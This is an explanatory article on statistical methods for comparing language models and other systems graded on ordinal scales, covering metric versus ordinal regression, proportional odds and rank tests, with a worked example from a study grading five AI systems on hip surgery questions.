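In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, Makino, She and colleagues (2025) reduced the grades to two categories for their regression. Five physicians graded the empathy of advice for people with a heart rhythm disorder, from 1 (very empathetic) to 5. GPT-4o averaged 2.06 and a human specialist 3.16. The researchers counted grades 1 and 2 as empathetic and the rest as not, which gave an odds ratio of 5.55 in GPT-4o's favour (95% interval 2.60 to 11.82).

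A third approach is the linear mixed model, which a 2020 paper recommended for evaluating generated text. It accounts for shared questions and raters but still assumes equal steps between grades. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) suggest that researchers may keep using metric methods because they don't know the alternatives, find them complicated or confusingly named, or expect reviewers to distrust anything unusual.

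### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke show that analyzing grades as numbers can produce a false difference in average latent quality, miss a real one, or reverse its direction. The clearest cases arise when one system's answers vary more in quality than the other's.

Suppose a five-level scale has thresholds at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each system's latent quality follows a normal distribution. System B has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while System A is more variable, with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the average grades for three possible values of A's latent mean. The errors match those in a figure from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*.

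| Latent mean of A | Latent mean of B | Average grade of A | Average grade of B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.97 | 4.48 | False alarm |
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.08 | 4.48 | Reversal |
| 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.48 | 4.48 | Miss |

The average grade is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that an answer exceeds each threshold. In the second row, system A exceeds the four thresholds with probabilities 0.945, 0.864, 0.726 and 0.540, so its average is 4.08. Its best answers get a 5 however far above 3 they are, while its worst fall to 1 or 2. Variation therefore lowers the average at the bottom of the scale without raising it at the top.

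Collecting more answers makes a t-test more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. With 100 independent answers from each system, it would declare B significantly better about 85% of the time in the second row, and about 96% of the time in the first, where the latent means are equal. Averaging several items does not help either, as Liddell and Kruschke found. If the systems had these distributions on each of ten items, their totals would average about 41 and 45, still in the wrong order.

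Even with equal spreads, a metric analysis can mislead when it compares two gaps. Suppose both systems have a spread of 1 and A's mean latent quality is always one unit above B's. On hard questions, where the latent means are 2.5 and 1.5, A's average grade is 0.93 higher than B's. On easy questions, where the means are 4 and 3, it is 0.50 higher, because many grades are already at the top of the scale. An analyst might conclude that A's advantage is mainly on hard questions, although it is the same on both kinds of question on the latent scale.

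Whether the second row of the table is really an error depends on what we mean by "better". These are the grades behind it:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 54% |
| System B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 48% | 50% |

Many users would sensibly prefer system B, which almost never gives a bad answer. System A's higher latent mean comes from brilliant answers that the scale cannot distinguish from very good ones. If the top threshold were 2.9 instead of 3, B would have a larger share of grades at or above every level, but A's latent mean would still be higher. The claim that A is better on average would then depend entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution above the top threshold, which no rater measured.

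### Letting the spread differ

Ordinal regression does not prevent this reversal if it assumes equal spreads, as the usual cumulative model does. That model, fitted to the grade percentages above with equal numbers of answers, puts the odds of a better grade about 1.4 times as high for system B.

The solution is to estimate a separate spread for each system. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal value is at or below z, the regression model becomes

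P(grade at most k) = Φ((threshold k − mean) / spread)

The reference system's mean is set to 0 and its spread to 1. In this example we can recover the other system's mean and spread by hand:

1. System B gets a 3 or lower 2.3% of the time and a 4 or lower 50% of the time. In a normal distribution, these percentages correspond to points 2 and 0 standard deviations below the mean, so the top two thresholds are 2 of B's standard deviations apart.
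2. For system A, the percentages are 27.4% and 46.0%, which correspond to 0.6 and 0.1 standard deviations below the mean. The same two thresholds are therefore only 0.5 of A's standard deviations apart.
3. A's spread must be 2 / 0.5 = 4 times B's.
4. The top threshold is at B's mean and 0.1 of A's standard deviations below A's mean. That distance equals 0.4 of B's standard deviations, or 0.2 on the original scale, so A's mean is 3.2.

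Real samples are much less clear. In 100 answers, system B would get only about two grades below 4, and the estimate of its spread would depend heavily on them. About one sample in ten would contain no grades below 4, leaving no finite estimate. Even without that problem, an 80% chance of detecting A's higher mean would require roughly 1,300 answers from each system. With fewer, the regression would usually be inconclusive about which mean is higher, which is still better than a confident wrong conclusion.

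### How much the choice matters in real data

Reversals also occur in real data. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching materials, compares viewers' ratings of two films. A t-test puts the second film 0.14 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.04 to 0.23), while a cumulative probit regression with unequal spreads puts it 0.20 lower (0.09 to 0.31). The author admits to cherry-picking the example.

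In another data set from the same materials, allowing for unequal spreads barely changed the estimate. The 1,160 festivalgoers in it rated their mood on six levels. The estimated difference in mood between people who had recently taken hallucinogens and those who had not was 0.39 standard deviations with equal spreads and 0.37 with unequal ones.

Syiem and Velloso give an example where ordinal regression seems to find effects that ANOVA missed. They reanalysed an experiment on learning a puzzle in virtual reality, in which participants rated nine kinds of workload. The original ANOVAs found no significant differences between four ways of learning. The cumulative regressions gave p-values below 0.05 for two workload ratings, physical demand (0.019) and stress (0.037), in the comparison between people who watched an avatar of themselves and people who did the task.

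This comparison isn't quite fair to ANOVA, which tests for any difference among all four groups. The regressions compared three groups with a fourth on nine ratings, for 27 tests in total, so we would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 by chance. Multiplying the two small p-values by three, for the three comparisons on each rating, raises them to 0.06 and 0.11. The number of tests may therefore explain the apparent discoveries better than the treatment of the grades does.

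### Missed differences in simulated evaluations

Howcroft and Rieser tested how often linear and ordinal mixed models detect a real difference between two text-generating systems. They first fitted ordinal probit regressions to existing human ratings of generated text to find realistic values for the thresholds and for the variation between raters and items. They then simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per item. The true difference ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. For each combination, they ran 100 simulated experiments and analysed the ratings with both models.

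The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model at every setting, and with 50 items it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and high variation, and almost disappeared when variation was extremely low. Of the 12 real systems with an estimated difference, nine had a difference smaller than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. With 100 items and three ratings each, detecting a difference of that size with 80% power required the ordinal model, except when variation was low.

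This advantage is surprisingly large, given that in the earlier four-level example a t-test needed 110 answers per system and an ordinal regression needed 108. Mixed models may behave differently, but the advantage could also come from how Howcroft and Rieser calculated the p-values. They used a method that allows for the limited amount of data for the linear model, but took the ordinal model's p-values straight from its software, which uses a normal approximation. If that approximation makes the p-values too small, the ordinal model would detect more real differences but would also raise more false alarms. Howcroft and Rieser did not measure false alarms, because they never simulated two equally good systems.

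They also generated all the ratings from ordinal probit models, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions were correct by design. The results are a good reason to consider ordinal regression for small studies, but not to assume that it halves the number of items needed.

### The defence of averages

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, defends metric methods against reviewers who reject them on principle. A t-test requires the averages, not the individual grades, to be roughly normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, averages of more than about 5 to 10 values are usually close enough to normal. Norman cites simulations from 1960 with groups of 5 and 15 drawn from normal, flat and strongly skewed distributions. In 17 of 20 cases, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate between 4% and 7%.

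Correlations are similarly robust. Norman calculated many of them from both the original numbers and their ranks, and the two versions were almost identical, even for severely skewed data. Metric methods also make it easy to divide variation among questions, raters and other sources. The intraclass correlation gives the same result as weighted kappa with squared distances, so there is no advantage in choosing kappa because it is "ordinal".

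Later simulations support Norman. *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology* reports that t-tests on patients' ratings have acceptable false alarm rates and more power than rank tests. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* finds parametric methods robust, with a modest loss of power compared with continuous measurements.

Averages are also easier to read. Most people understand a gap of 0.35 of a level, while an odds ratio needs explaining. Anyone can check an average from a table of grades without special software.

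Norman concludes that researchers can use these methods with "no fear" of a wrong conclusion, even when variances are unequal. But Norman concedes that, strictly speaking, the methods do not support inferences about the latent characteristic behind the numbers. This distinction between the numbers and the latent characteristic explains much of the dispute. In the reversal example, the t-test correctly finds that system B gets a higher average grade. The result is misleading only if we take it to mean that B's average latent quality is higher. The robustness studies Norman cites examined whether a test gives correct results about the numbers, so they could not have revealed this problem.

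Norman's position holds up well when two systems have the same spread and thresholds. The system with higher latent quality will then have the higher average grade under any labels that increase from level to level. If their latent quality is equal, their grades have the same distribution, so a t-test is a fair test of whether the systems differ.

Liddell and Kruschke's concerns apply when spreads differ and many grades are near one end of the scale, or when a study compares the sizes of gaps. They also matter for predicting individual grades. A normal curve with system B's average and standard deviation puts about 17% of its grades above 5, the highest possible grade.

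Bürkner and Vuorre argue that checking whether a metric analysis is good enough often requires fitting an ordinal regression, so researchers may as well report the ordinal results. A table of grades can be enough, though, to show the direction of a difference. If one system has at least as large a share of grades at or above every level as the other, and a larger share at one level or more, its average is higher under any numeric labels that increase with the grade. This is because the average equals the lowest label plus the sum of each step between labels multiplied by the share of grades above that step.

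*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) also recommends checking whether a method's statistical assumptions are plausible, instead of ruling methods out because data are ordinal.

### What rank tests keep and lose

A rank test doesn't require choosing numeric labels for the grades. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann-Whitney test, ranks all the grades from two systems together, gives tied grades their average rank, and compares the systems' rank totals. The test is closely related to the proportional odds model, but on its own it gives a p-value, not an odds ratio.

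Rank tests also make it harder to account for shared questions and raters. The Friedman test uses the shared questions by ranking the systems separately on each one, but it treats a one-grade difference the same as a three-grade difference. In Syiem and Velloso's sample, researchers most often followed it with the signed-rank test, which assumes equal steps between grades, an assumption the Friedman test avoids.

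Evidence on the power of rank tests is mixed. Some simulations favour t-tests, but *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1998 study in which the Wilcoxon test had more power on Likert data and controlled false alarms better.

They argue that both kinds of test can mislead when neither set of grades is higher throughout. They use a survey from March 2020 in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how well President Trump and their state officials were handling the pandemic.

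| Rated | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 24% | 25% | 19% | 32% |
| State officials | 21% | 49% | 22% | 8% |

Trump received more of both the best and the worst ratings than state officials did, so a single verdict about who did better leaves out most of the result. The respondents' party explains the pattern. Among Republicans, 47% rated Trump excellent and 21% rated state officials excellent, while among Democrats, 56% rated Trump poor and 7% rated state officials poor. In a comparison of language models, the question's topic could have a similar effect, with one system rated excellent on some topics and poor on others.

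*Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, a blog post by a statistician, argues that rank tests do not really make weaker assumptions. When one system has more excellent answers and also more dangerous ones, any comparison has to weigh the two against each other. A rank test does this automatically, based on how common each grade is, regardless of how much the grade matters. In the reversal example, it would favour the consistent system B, whose concordance probability is 0.55.

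Rank comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose system A always gets a 3, system B gets a 2 for 60% of its answers and a 5 for 40%, and system C gets a 1 for 40% and a 4 for 60%. A random answer from A beats one from B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No overall ranking can agree with all three results. Averages always give a consistent order, here B, A, C, but that order depends on the numbers assigned to the grades.

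### Splitting grades into acceptable and unacceptable

Dividing a scale in two does not avoid the problem of unequal steps. Counting poor and moderate as 0, and good and excellent as 1, makes the step from moderate to good the only one that matters. Norman, who tolerates most violations of statistical rules, warns that such a split can reduce power "enormously".

The cost depends on where we make the cut. These are the sample sizes for the earlier four-level example, with an odds ratio of 2 and 80% power:

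| Outcome | Answers per system |
|---|---|
| All four grades | 108 |
| Good or better | 135 |
| Excellent | 177 |
| Moderate or better | 394 |

Splitting the grades into two groups near the middle requires relatively few extra answers. Separating poor answers from the rest requires nearly four times as many answers as using all the grades, because only about 9% of answers are poor.

Splitting the scale into two categories may still be the right choice, even if it takes a larger study. A hospital deciding whether patients can safely use a system may care mainly about how often it gives a dangerous answer. An odds ratio for the whole scale doesn't measure that, especially if the system's advantage comes from turning good answers into excellent ones. The hospital needs the percentage of dangerous answers, with a confidence interval.

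The choice of cut can also decide which system wins. In the reversal example, system B wins with a cut at 3, because nearly all of its answers get a 3 or better, compared with 86% of system A's, but A wins with a cut at 5, by 54% to 50%. Researchers should therefore choose the cut before they see the grades, based on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. They should also publish the full table of grades so that readers can apply a different cut.

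## When one odds ratio does not describe the difference

The proportional odds model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every cut. If that were true, there would be no need to choose a cut, but real grades never fit the assumption exactly. The odds ratios may differ slightly in size from cut to cut, which does little harm. They may also fall on opposite sides of 1, so that one system is ahead at the top of the scale and behind at the bottom.

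### A higher odds ratio and more harmful answers

Suppose raters grade 200 answers from each of two systems, on a scale whose lowest grade is "harmful".

| Grade | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 24 (12%) | 8 (4%) |
| Moderate | 40 (20%) | 64 (32%) |
| Good | 48 (24%) | 80 (40%) |
| Excellent | 88 (44%) | 48 (24%) |

An ordinal regression gives an odds ratio of 1.54 in favour of system A, with a p-value of 0.02. A paper that printed only this result would tell readers that A is better, although A gave three times as many harmful answers as B. The odds ratios at each level show the problem:

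| Event | Odds ratio, A against B |
|---|---|
| Moderate or better | 0.31 |
| Good or better | 1.20 |
| Excellent | 2.49 |

The single ratio is a weighted average of these three, and the lowest cut gets little weight because few answers are harmful. As a result, the fitted regression puts A and B in the wrong order at the bottom of the scale. It predicts that 6% of A's answers and 9% of B's are harmful, when the true figures are 12% and 4%. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) describes poor risk estimates like these when proportional odds does not hold.

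Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) discuss a real case from medicine in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*. RESCUEicp was a trial of skull surgery after brain injury. The common odds ratio favoured surgery, but there were signs that surgery left more patients in a vegetative state or severely disabled, and fewer with a good recovery.

Most failures of the proportional odds assumption are milder. *Estimation of the odds ratio in a proportional odds model* (2021) simulated a million patients under conditions that break the assumption. The odds ratios at the five cuts ranged from 1.34 to 1.62, so reporting only the common odds ratio of 1.48 would lose little information.

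The odds ratio can change with the cut between grades even when two systems differ only by a shift in latent quality. *Generalized Odds Ratios for Ordinal Data* (Agresti, 1980) cites a calculation for two normal distributions with equal variance and means one standard deviation apart. The odds ratio is 5.0 when the cut divides the combined population in half and 10.2 when it separates off the top 5%. A shift alone cannot produce odds ratios on opposite sides of 1, but they can arise when one system's latent quality is more variable than the other's.

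### Checking the assumption

The simplest check is to calculate the odds ratio at each cut and plot it with its confidence interval. The plot can mislead because the ratios vary a good deal by chance. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, simulated ten trials of 210 patients in which the true odds ratio was 0.3 at all six cuts. At the highest cut, the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 1.00.

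The Brant test, published in 1990, turns this comparison into a p-value. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate binary regression at each cut.
2. Work out how the estimates vary together, since all of them use the same answers.
3. Test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

If one system has no harmful answers, the odds ratio at the lowest cut has no finite estimate and the test does not give a valid result.

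A likelihood-ratio test instead compares the proportional odds model with one that estimates a separate odds ratio at every cut. In the example, the second model has three odds ratios instead of one, so the test statistic has two degrees of freedom. Buis and Williams, in *Using simulation to inspect the performance of a test*, list five tests for the statistics program Stata and describe Brant's test as an approximation to the Wald test, another of the five.

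If the percentages stay the same, the likelihood-ratio statistic grows in proportion to the number of answers. These are the results for the percentages in the example:

| Answers per system | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 28.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 25 answers each, A would have three harmful answers and B one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Small studies therefore rarely reject the proportional odds assumption, even when it is badly wrong.

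A large study can reject the proportional odds assumption over differences that hardly matter. In *Body roundness index and self-reported oral health among US adults*, people rated their oral health on five levels. The test rejected proportional odds (p = 0.01), but the four odds ratios for each extra unit of body roundness ranged only from 1.065 to 1.099. Since all four were above 1 and close together, the test result was no reason to stop using a single odds ratio as the summary.

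Passing a test of the proportional odds assumption isn't much reassurance either. *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes in COVID-19*, a review of clinical trials, compared the common odds ratio with the odds ratio for being alive. The two differed by 16.8% in the main analysis, and by 27.5% in the 11 analyses whose investigators had checked the assumption and ruled out a violation. That group is small, but it provides no evidence that the checks identified trials where one odds ratio was enough.

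According to *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models*, a page of advice on Harrell's website, the score test can reject proportional odds far too often when some grades are rare or missing. Harmful grades are often rare or missing. All of these tests are also unreliable if they treat several raters' grades of the same answer as independent.

Long and colleagues show that it is a mistake to test proportional odds first and then decide how to compare the groups, as researchers sometimes do. If two systems have identical grade distributions, every odds ratio equals 1 and proportional odds holds automatically, so a test for any difference needs no preliminary check. Their simulation used the common odds ratio if the check passed and a general chi-square test if it failed, which raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%.

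The test of the common odds ratio can still miss a real difference. When Long and colleagues simulated effects in opposite directions that cancelled out exactly, the test detected them only 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. The chi-square test, which checks for any difference in the percentages, detected them more often.

### Harrell's defence of the single ratio

The biostatistician Frank Harrell (2020) argues in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* that the common odds ratio remains useful when the proportional odds assumption fails. He starts from the Wilcoxon test, which many researchers accept without asking about proportional odds. When a proportional odds model compares two groups and has no other terms, its score test is the Wilcoxon test.

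The score test measures the slope of the log-likelihood at a shift of zero between the systems. In the example, a shift of zero gives both systems the pooled percentages, which are 8% harmful, 26% moderate, 32% good and 34% excellent. Each answer contributes to the slope the share of all grades below its own minus the share above it. A harmful answer contributes −0.92, a moderate one −0.58, a good one 0 and an excellent one 0.66. These numbers are the Wilcoxon ranks on a different scale.

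They average 0.064 for system A and −0.064 for system B. Adding half the gap between these averages to 0.5 gives the concordance probability, 0.564. This is the chance that a random answer from A gets a higher grade than a random answer from B, with ties counting as half. Since the log-likelihood has only one peak, its slope at zero also determines whether the odds ratio is above or below 1. The odds ratio and the Wilcoxon test therefore always put the same system ahead.

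They also nearly agree about how far ahead it is. From simulated samples, Harrell derived the approximation

concordance probability ≈ OR^0.66 / (1 + OR^0.66)

An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a concordance probability of about 0.61, and an odds ratio of 3 to about 0.67. In the example, the formula converts the odds ratio of 1.54 to a concordance probability of 0.57, close to the actual 0.564. If the regression includes other terms, the result applies to two answers with the same values of those terms, such as the same question and rater.

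In a larger study, Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, simulated 8,400 trials with 20 to 1,000 participants and changed the exponent slightly, to 0.65. The smaller group made up at least about a third of each trial. Half of the settings called for a scale of 4 to 10 levels and half for a finer one, though one type of trial ignored this setting. The outcomes came from three sources:

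| Source of the outcomes | Mean error in the concordance probability |
|---|---|
| The same distribution for both groups | 0.0016 |
| Unrelated random probabilities for each group | 0.0033 |
| Normal distributions with different means and spreads | 0.0081 |
| All trials | 0.0043 |

The second and third sources can violate proportional odds severely, and the error rose with the size of the violation. The error exceeded 0.075 in only six trials, all with 20 to 40 participants and mostly with unequal groups and many ties. In one of them, all 12 members of one group had the same outcome and nobody in the other group had a lower one. The odds ratio has no finite estimate in that case, and the formula gave 1.00 when the true figure was 0.88. A small comparison in which one system earns only top grades could have the same problem.

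The formula can be just as accurate for real data with unequal odds ratios. Harrell analyses nausea, rated on six levels, in 219 cancer patients, some of whom received the drug cisplatin. The published counts give odds ratios between 1.4 and 3.5, depending on where the scale is cut. The formula converts the common odds ratio of 2.49 to a concordance probability of 0.646, compared with an exact value of 0.647.

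These results establish that the odds ratio and the concordance probability are nearly the same summary, but not that either one describes a difference well. In the example with harmful answers, both favour system A, and neither shows the harm.

Harrell also quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who asks why anyone who would accept either of two cuts on a three-level scale should object to a compromise between them. This is persuasive for people who would accept either cut. But a hospital that cares about harmful answers would not accept a cut between "excellent" and the rest in place of one that separates harmful answers from the others.

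Harrell notes that an overall benefit may come with a higher death rate, and recommends a more flexible regression for that case. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* likewise makes an exception for a major reversal of direction at some cuts, if the sample is large enough to show it.

### Requiring an advantage at every level

Schnuerch and colleagues argue for a stricter condition, stochastic dominance. Under this condition, a summary of two sets of ratings is meaningful only if one set lies above the other at every level, or at least never below it. The condition also applies to common odds ratios.

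They illustrate it with two invented surveys that ask 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario I, Marines | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Scenario I, students | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Scenario II, Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Scenario II, students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

In Scenario I, the students are sadder wherever we cut the scale, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.3. In Scenario II, more students than Marines are sad at least sometimes, but more Marines are always sad. The odds ratios there, from the lowest cut to the highest, are 12.7, 6.0, 2.7 and 0.58.

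The concordance probability is the chance that a random student is sadder than a random Marine, with ties counting as half. It is 0.60 in Scenario I and 0.63 in Scenario II, so it doesn't show this difference between the scenarios. The higher value is misleading as a summary of Scenario II.

To decide which pattern the data support, Schnuerch and colleagues give both groups the same normal latent distribution and let their thresholds differ. They then compare four statistical models of the differences:

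| Statistical model | Differences between the groups' thresholds |
|---|---|
| Null | All zero |
| Shift | All equal, as in ordinary ordinal probit regression |
| Dominance | Any size, but all in the same direction |
| Unconstrained | Any size and either direction |

A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicted the data than another did. The shift model predicted best for Scenario I. For the survey about President Trump and state officials, the unconstrained model predicted best by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Within each party, the dominance model predicted best, so splitting the data by party allowed a simple conclusion. With a tenth as many respondents, the unconstrained model still predicted the combined data about 8 times better than the dominance model did.

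The evidence can be much weaker in samples of ordinary size. In a comparison of 411 and 311 opinions about an immigration ban, the dominance model had the most support, but only by about 1.3 to 1 over the shift model and about 5 to 1 over the null model. A study with 26 answers per system would often leave several of the four models plausible.

Harrell agrees with Schnuerch and colleagues on the arithmetic, but they have different questions. Harrell wants to know which group tends to do better overall, and the common odds ratio shows this whether or not proportional odds holds. Schnuerch and colleagues want a conclusion that is true at each level. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, a review of clinical trials, similarly treats proportional odds as less important for determining which treatment is better on average than for estimating effects or probabilities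 across the levels.

An overall verdict may be enough for choosing a system to draft routine emails, but not when the lowest grade means danger to a patient. Even so, a strict dominance rule would not allow an overall verdict when one system is far ahead everywhere except for one extra harmful answer in a thousand. It seems more sensible to ask whether a reversal is large enough to affect the decision than whether one exists.

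### What the remedies cost

Reporting the percentage of each system's answers at each grade takes almost no work, and Long and colleagues recommend always doing so. However, the percentages don't give readers a single verdict, and those for rare grades are imprecise. The percentages should be either observed or estimated by a regression that doesn't force proportional odds. Otherwise they may repeat the error in the example, where the fitted regression predicted fewer harmful answers from system A than from system B.

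Separate binary regressions give an odds ratio for each level. In the example, the odds of a harmful answer are 3.3 times as high for system A, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.5. The interval is wide because the regression looks at only one level.

A common odds ratio that is slightly wrong for a particular cut can still be closer to the true ratio there than a separate estimate for that cut, because it is estimated more precisely. In data on 148 patients, Harrell calculated that the common ratio was typically more accurate unless it differed from the true ratio at the cut by a factor of more than about 1.5. This threshold shrinks as the sample grows. In the example with harmful answers, the common ratio of 1.54 is about five times the ratio of 0.31 at the lowest cut.

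A partial proportional odds model allows different effects at different levels within one regression. With x equal to 1 for system A and 0 for system B, it might be

log(P(grade at most k) / P(grade above k)) = threshold k − (b_k·x + topic)

The system's effect is a separate shift b_k at each threshold, while the question's topic has the same effect at every threshold. With two systems and no other terms, this regression reproduces the observed percentages. It becomes useful when we want to adjust for something else, such as topic.

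Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, tested these models in 162 simulated scenarios with 3, 7 or 11 outcome levels. When the proportional odds assumption did not hold, the partial proportional odds model and separate binary regressions both estimated the odds ratio at each cut with little bias. The ordinary proportional odds model did worst on long scales where a large effect appeared only at the highest cut, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true odds ratio for that cut.

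Selman and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model may be acceptable on short scales even when the assumption fails. This may be partly because some of their short scales had smaller violations. In one set of scenarios, the true odds ratios were 0.80 and 0.85 on the three-level scale but ranged from 0.80 to 1.37 on the eleven-level scale. The example with harmful answers has only four levels, yet its common odds ratio is badly misleading.

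The smallest trial that Selman and colleagues simulated had 1,500 participants, far more than the number of answers in most comparisons of language models. When they applied the partial proportional odds model to a real COVID-19 trial, it gave strange estimates where an outcome level had few or no patients. They recommend separate binary regressions in such cases.

The partial model can also produce impossible predictions. In the example, the log odds of "moderate or better" and "good or better" are 2.6 apart for system B but only 1.2 apart for system A. Suppose we also let the effect of the topic vary by level, and a difficult topic narrows the gap by 1.4. For system A on that topic, "moderate or better" would be less likely than "good or better", so the moderate grade would have a negative probability.

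Another drawback of the partial model is that its odds ratios do not measure a distance in latent quality, though the model can still describe percentages. Walker (2016), in *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models*, proves that effects that vary by level are incompatible with one latent scale with fixed thresholds. If system A's shift differs by level, one shift may place an answer in the moderate range while another places the same answer in the good range. In Walker's simulations, even very small differences between the effects left up to about 3% of outcomes without a definite grade.

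Restricting how the effects may vary across cuts can make the estimates more precise. An analyst could estimate one odds ratio for avoiding harm and another for all higher cuts, or assume that the log odds ratio changes by the same amount from each cut to the next. In simulations by Selman and colleagues, such models gave more precise estimates than the unrestricted model when the assumed pattern was right, but biased estimates when it was wrong. Researchers therefore need a reason for the pattern before they see the grades.

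A Bayesian version compromises by using a prior that pulls the odds ratios towards each other unless the data clearly separate them. Harrell simulated 100 patients per group on a three-level scale, with true odds ratios of 1.56 and 2.25. For the lower cut, the typical error on the log scale was 0.36 with proportional odds, 0.31 with separate odds ratios and no such prior, and 0.30 with a moderately sceptical prior. Most of the improvement came from dropping the proportional odds assumption. Selman and colleagues found that tighter priors introduced some bias in their much larger trials, where the prior was less needed.

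These regressions don't determine how many excellent answers make up for a harmful one. Long and colleagues suggest adding an analysis that gives each level a utility, a number for how desirable it is. In the example, suppose the steps from moderate to good and from good to excellent are worth 1 point each. System A then has the higher average utility unless the step from harmful to moderate is worth more than 3 points. Utilities are partly subjective, and published values for the same stroke outcomes differ between countries, but reporting the 3-point threshold lets readers apply their own.

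## A worked comparison: five systems on 26 hip surgery questions

The hip study by Alalman and colleagues shows how these methods behave on real data, because it reports full grade counts, several regressions and an equivalence test for the same 130 answers. It is much less useful as a ranking, since the answers date from November 2024 to February 2025 and OpenAI and Google have since replaced several of the versions tested. Large gaps are harder to find among newer systems. Pujol, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Four general-purpose large language models*, report that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 performed comparably on questions about knee replacement. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

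### The design and the grades

Each question corresponds to one numbered recommendation in the guideline. Eight are about diagnosis and imaging, four about how much the patient suffers, three about alternatives to surgery, three about contraindications, and eight about risk factors such as smoking and weight. None describes an individual patient, so the study tests whether a system can reproduce the guideline, which is easier than applying it to a case.

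Three systems were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The other two were Gemini Advanced, from Google, and Consensus Premium, a search product that bases its answers on research papers it retrieves. The researchers used the public websites with default settings, opened a new chat for every question and kept the first answer. They were comparing whole products, including any search functions and hidden instructions, so the results can't show whether one underlying language model is better than another.

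| System | Poor | Moderate | Good | Excellent | Mean (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 6 | 19 | 3.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 17 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3.27 |
| Gemini Advanced | 1 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 3.08 |
| Consensus search product | 2 | 9 | 14 | 1 | 2.54 |

The paper as first submitted treated the 130 answers as independent. The published version relies on a cumulative mixed model with a random intercept for the question, and keeps the older analyses for comparison. With Holm's correction, seven of the ten pairs of systems differ significantly in the mixed model, compared with four in rank tests that ignore the shared questions. The methods differ in other ways too, but much of the gain probably comes from comparing systems within each question.

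### Gemini Advanced against the Consensus search product

The odds ratios between these two systems vary a good deal with the cut. The intervals here treat the answers as independent.

| Event | Gemini Advanced | Consensus search product | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or better | 25 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 2.1 | 0.2 to 25 |
| Good or better | 20 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 2.4 | 0.7 to 8.1 |
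| Excellent | 9 of 26 | 1 of 26 | 13.2 | 1.5 to 114 |

The ordinary cumulative regression, fitted to all five systems at once, gives a single odds ratio of 3.6 (95% interval 1.3 to 10.3). This is larger than the ratio at either of the two lower cuts and about a quarter of the ratio at the top cut.

The top ratio depends on the Consensus product's one excellent answer. If the surgeons had graded one more of its good answers as excellent, the ratio would fall from 13.2 to 6.4. If the ratio were 3.6 at every cut and Gemini's grades stayed the same, the Consensus product would have about 3 excellent answers instead of 1, and about 12 good or better instead of 15. Differences of two or three answers could easily be due to chance.

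The study's test of proportional odds did not reject the assumption (p = 0.63), but it had little chance of doing so. It compared the mixed model with one that had eight extra parameters, and only three of the 130 answers were poor, which left little data for estimating the lowest cut. The p-value is therefore weak support for using 3.6 at every level.

The direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Gemini had a larger share of answers at or above every level than the Consensus product, so its average would be higher under any numbering that gives better grades higher numbers. Pairing each of Gemini's 26 answers with each of the Consensus product's gives 676 pairs. Gemini has the higher grade in 356 and the two tie in 210. Counting each tie as half, the concordance probability is (356 + 105) / 676, or 0.68. Harrell's formula gives a similar figure, 0.70, from the fitted odds ratio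 of 3.6.

### Why GPT-4o's odds ratio is both 51.8 and 21.3

For GPT-4o against the Consensus product, the odds ratio is 51.8 in the mixed model, which compares two answers to the same question, and 21.3 in the ordinary regression, which compares answers pooled across all 26 questions. Some questions were much easier than others. The random intercept has a standard deviation of 1.31, so on a question one standard deviation easier than average, any system's odds of a better grade are about 3.7 times as high.

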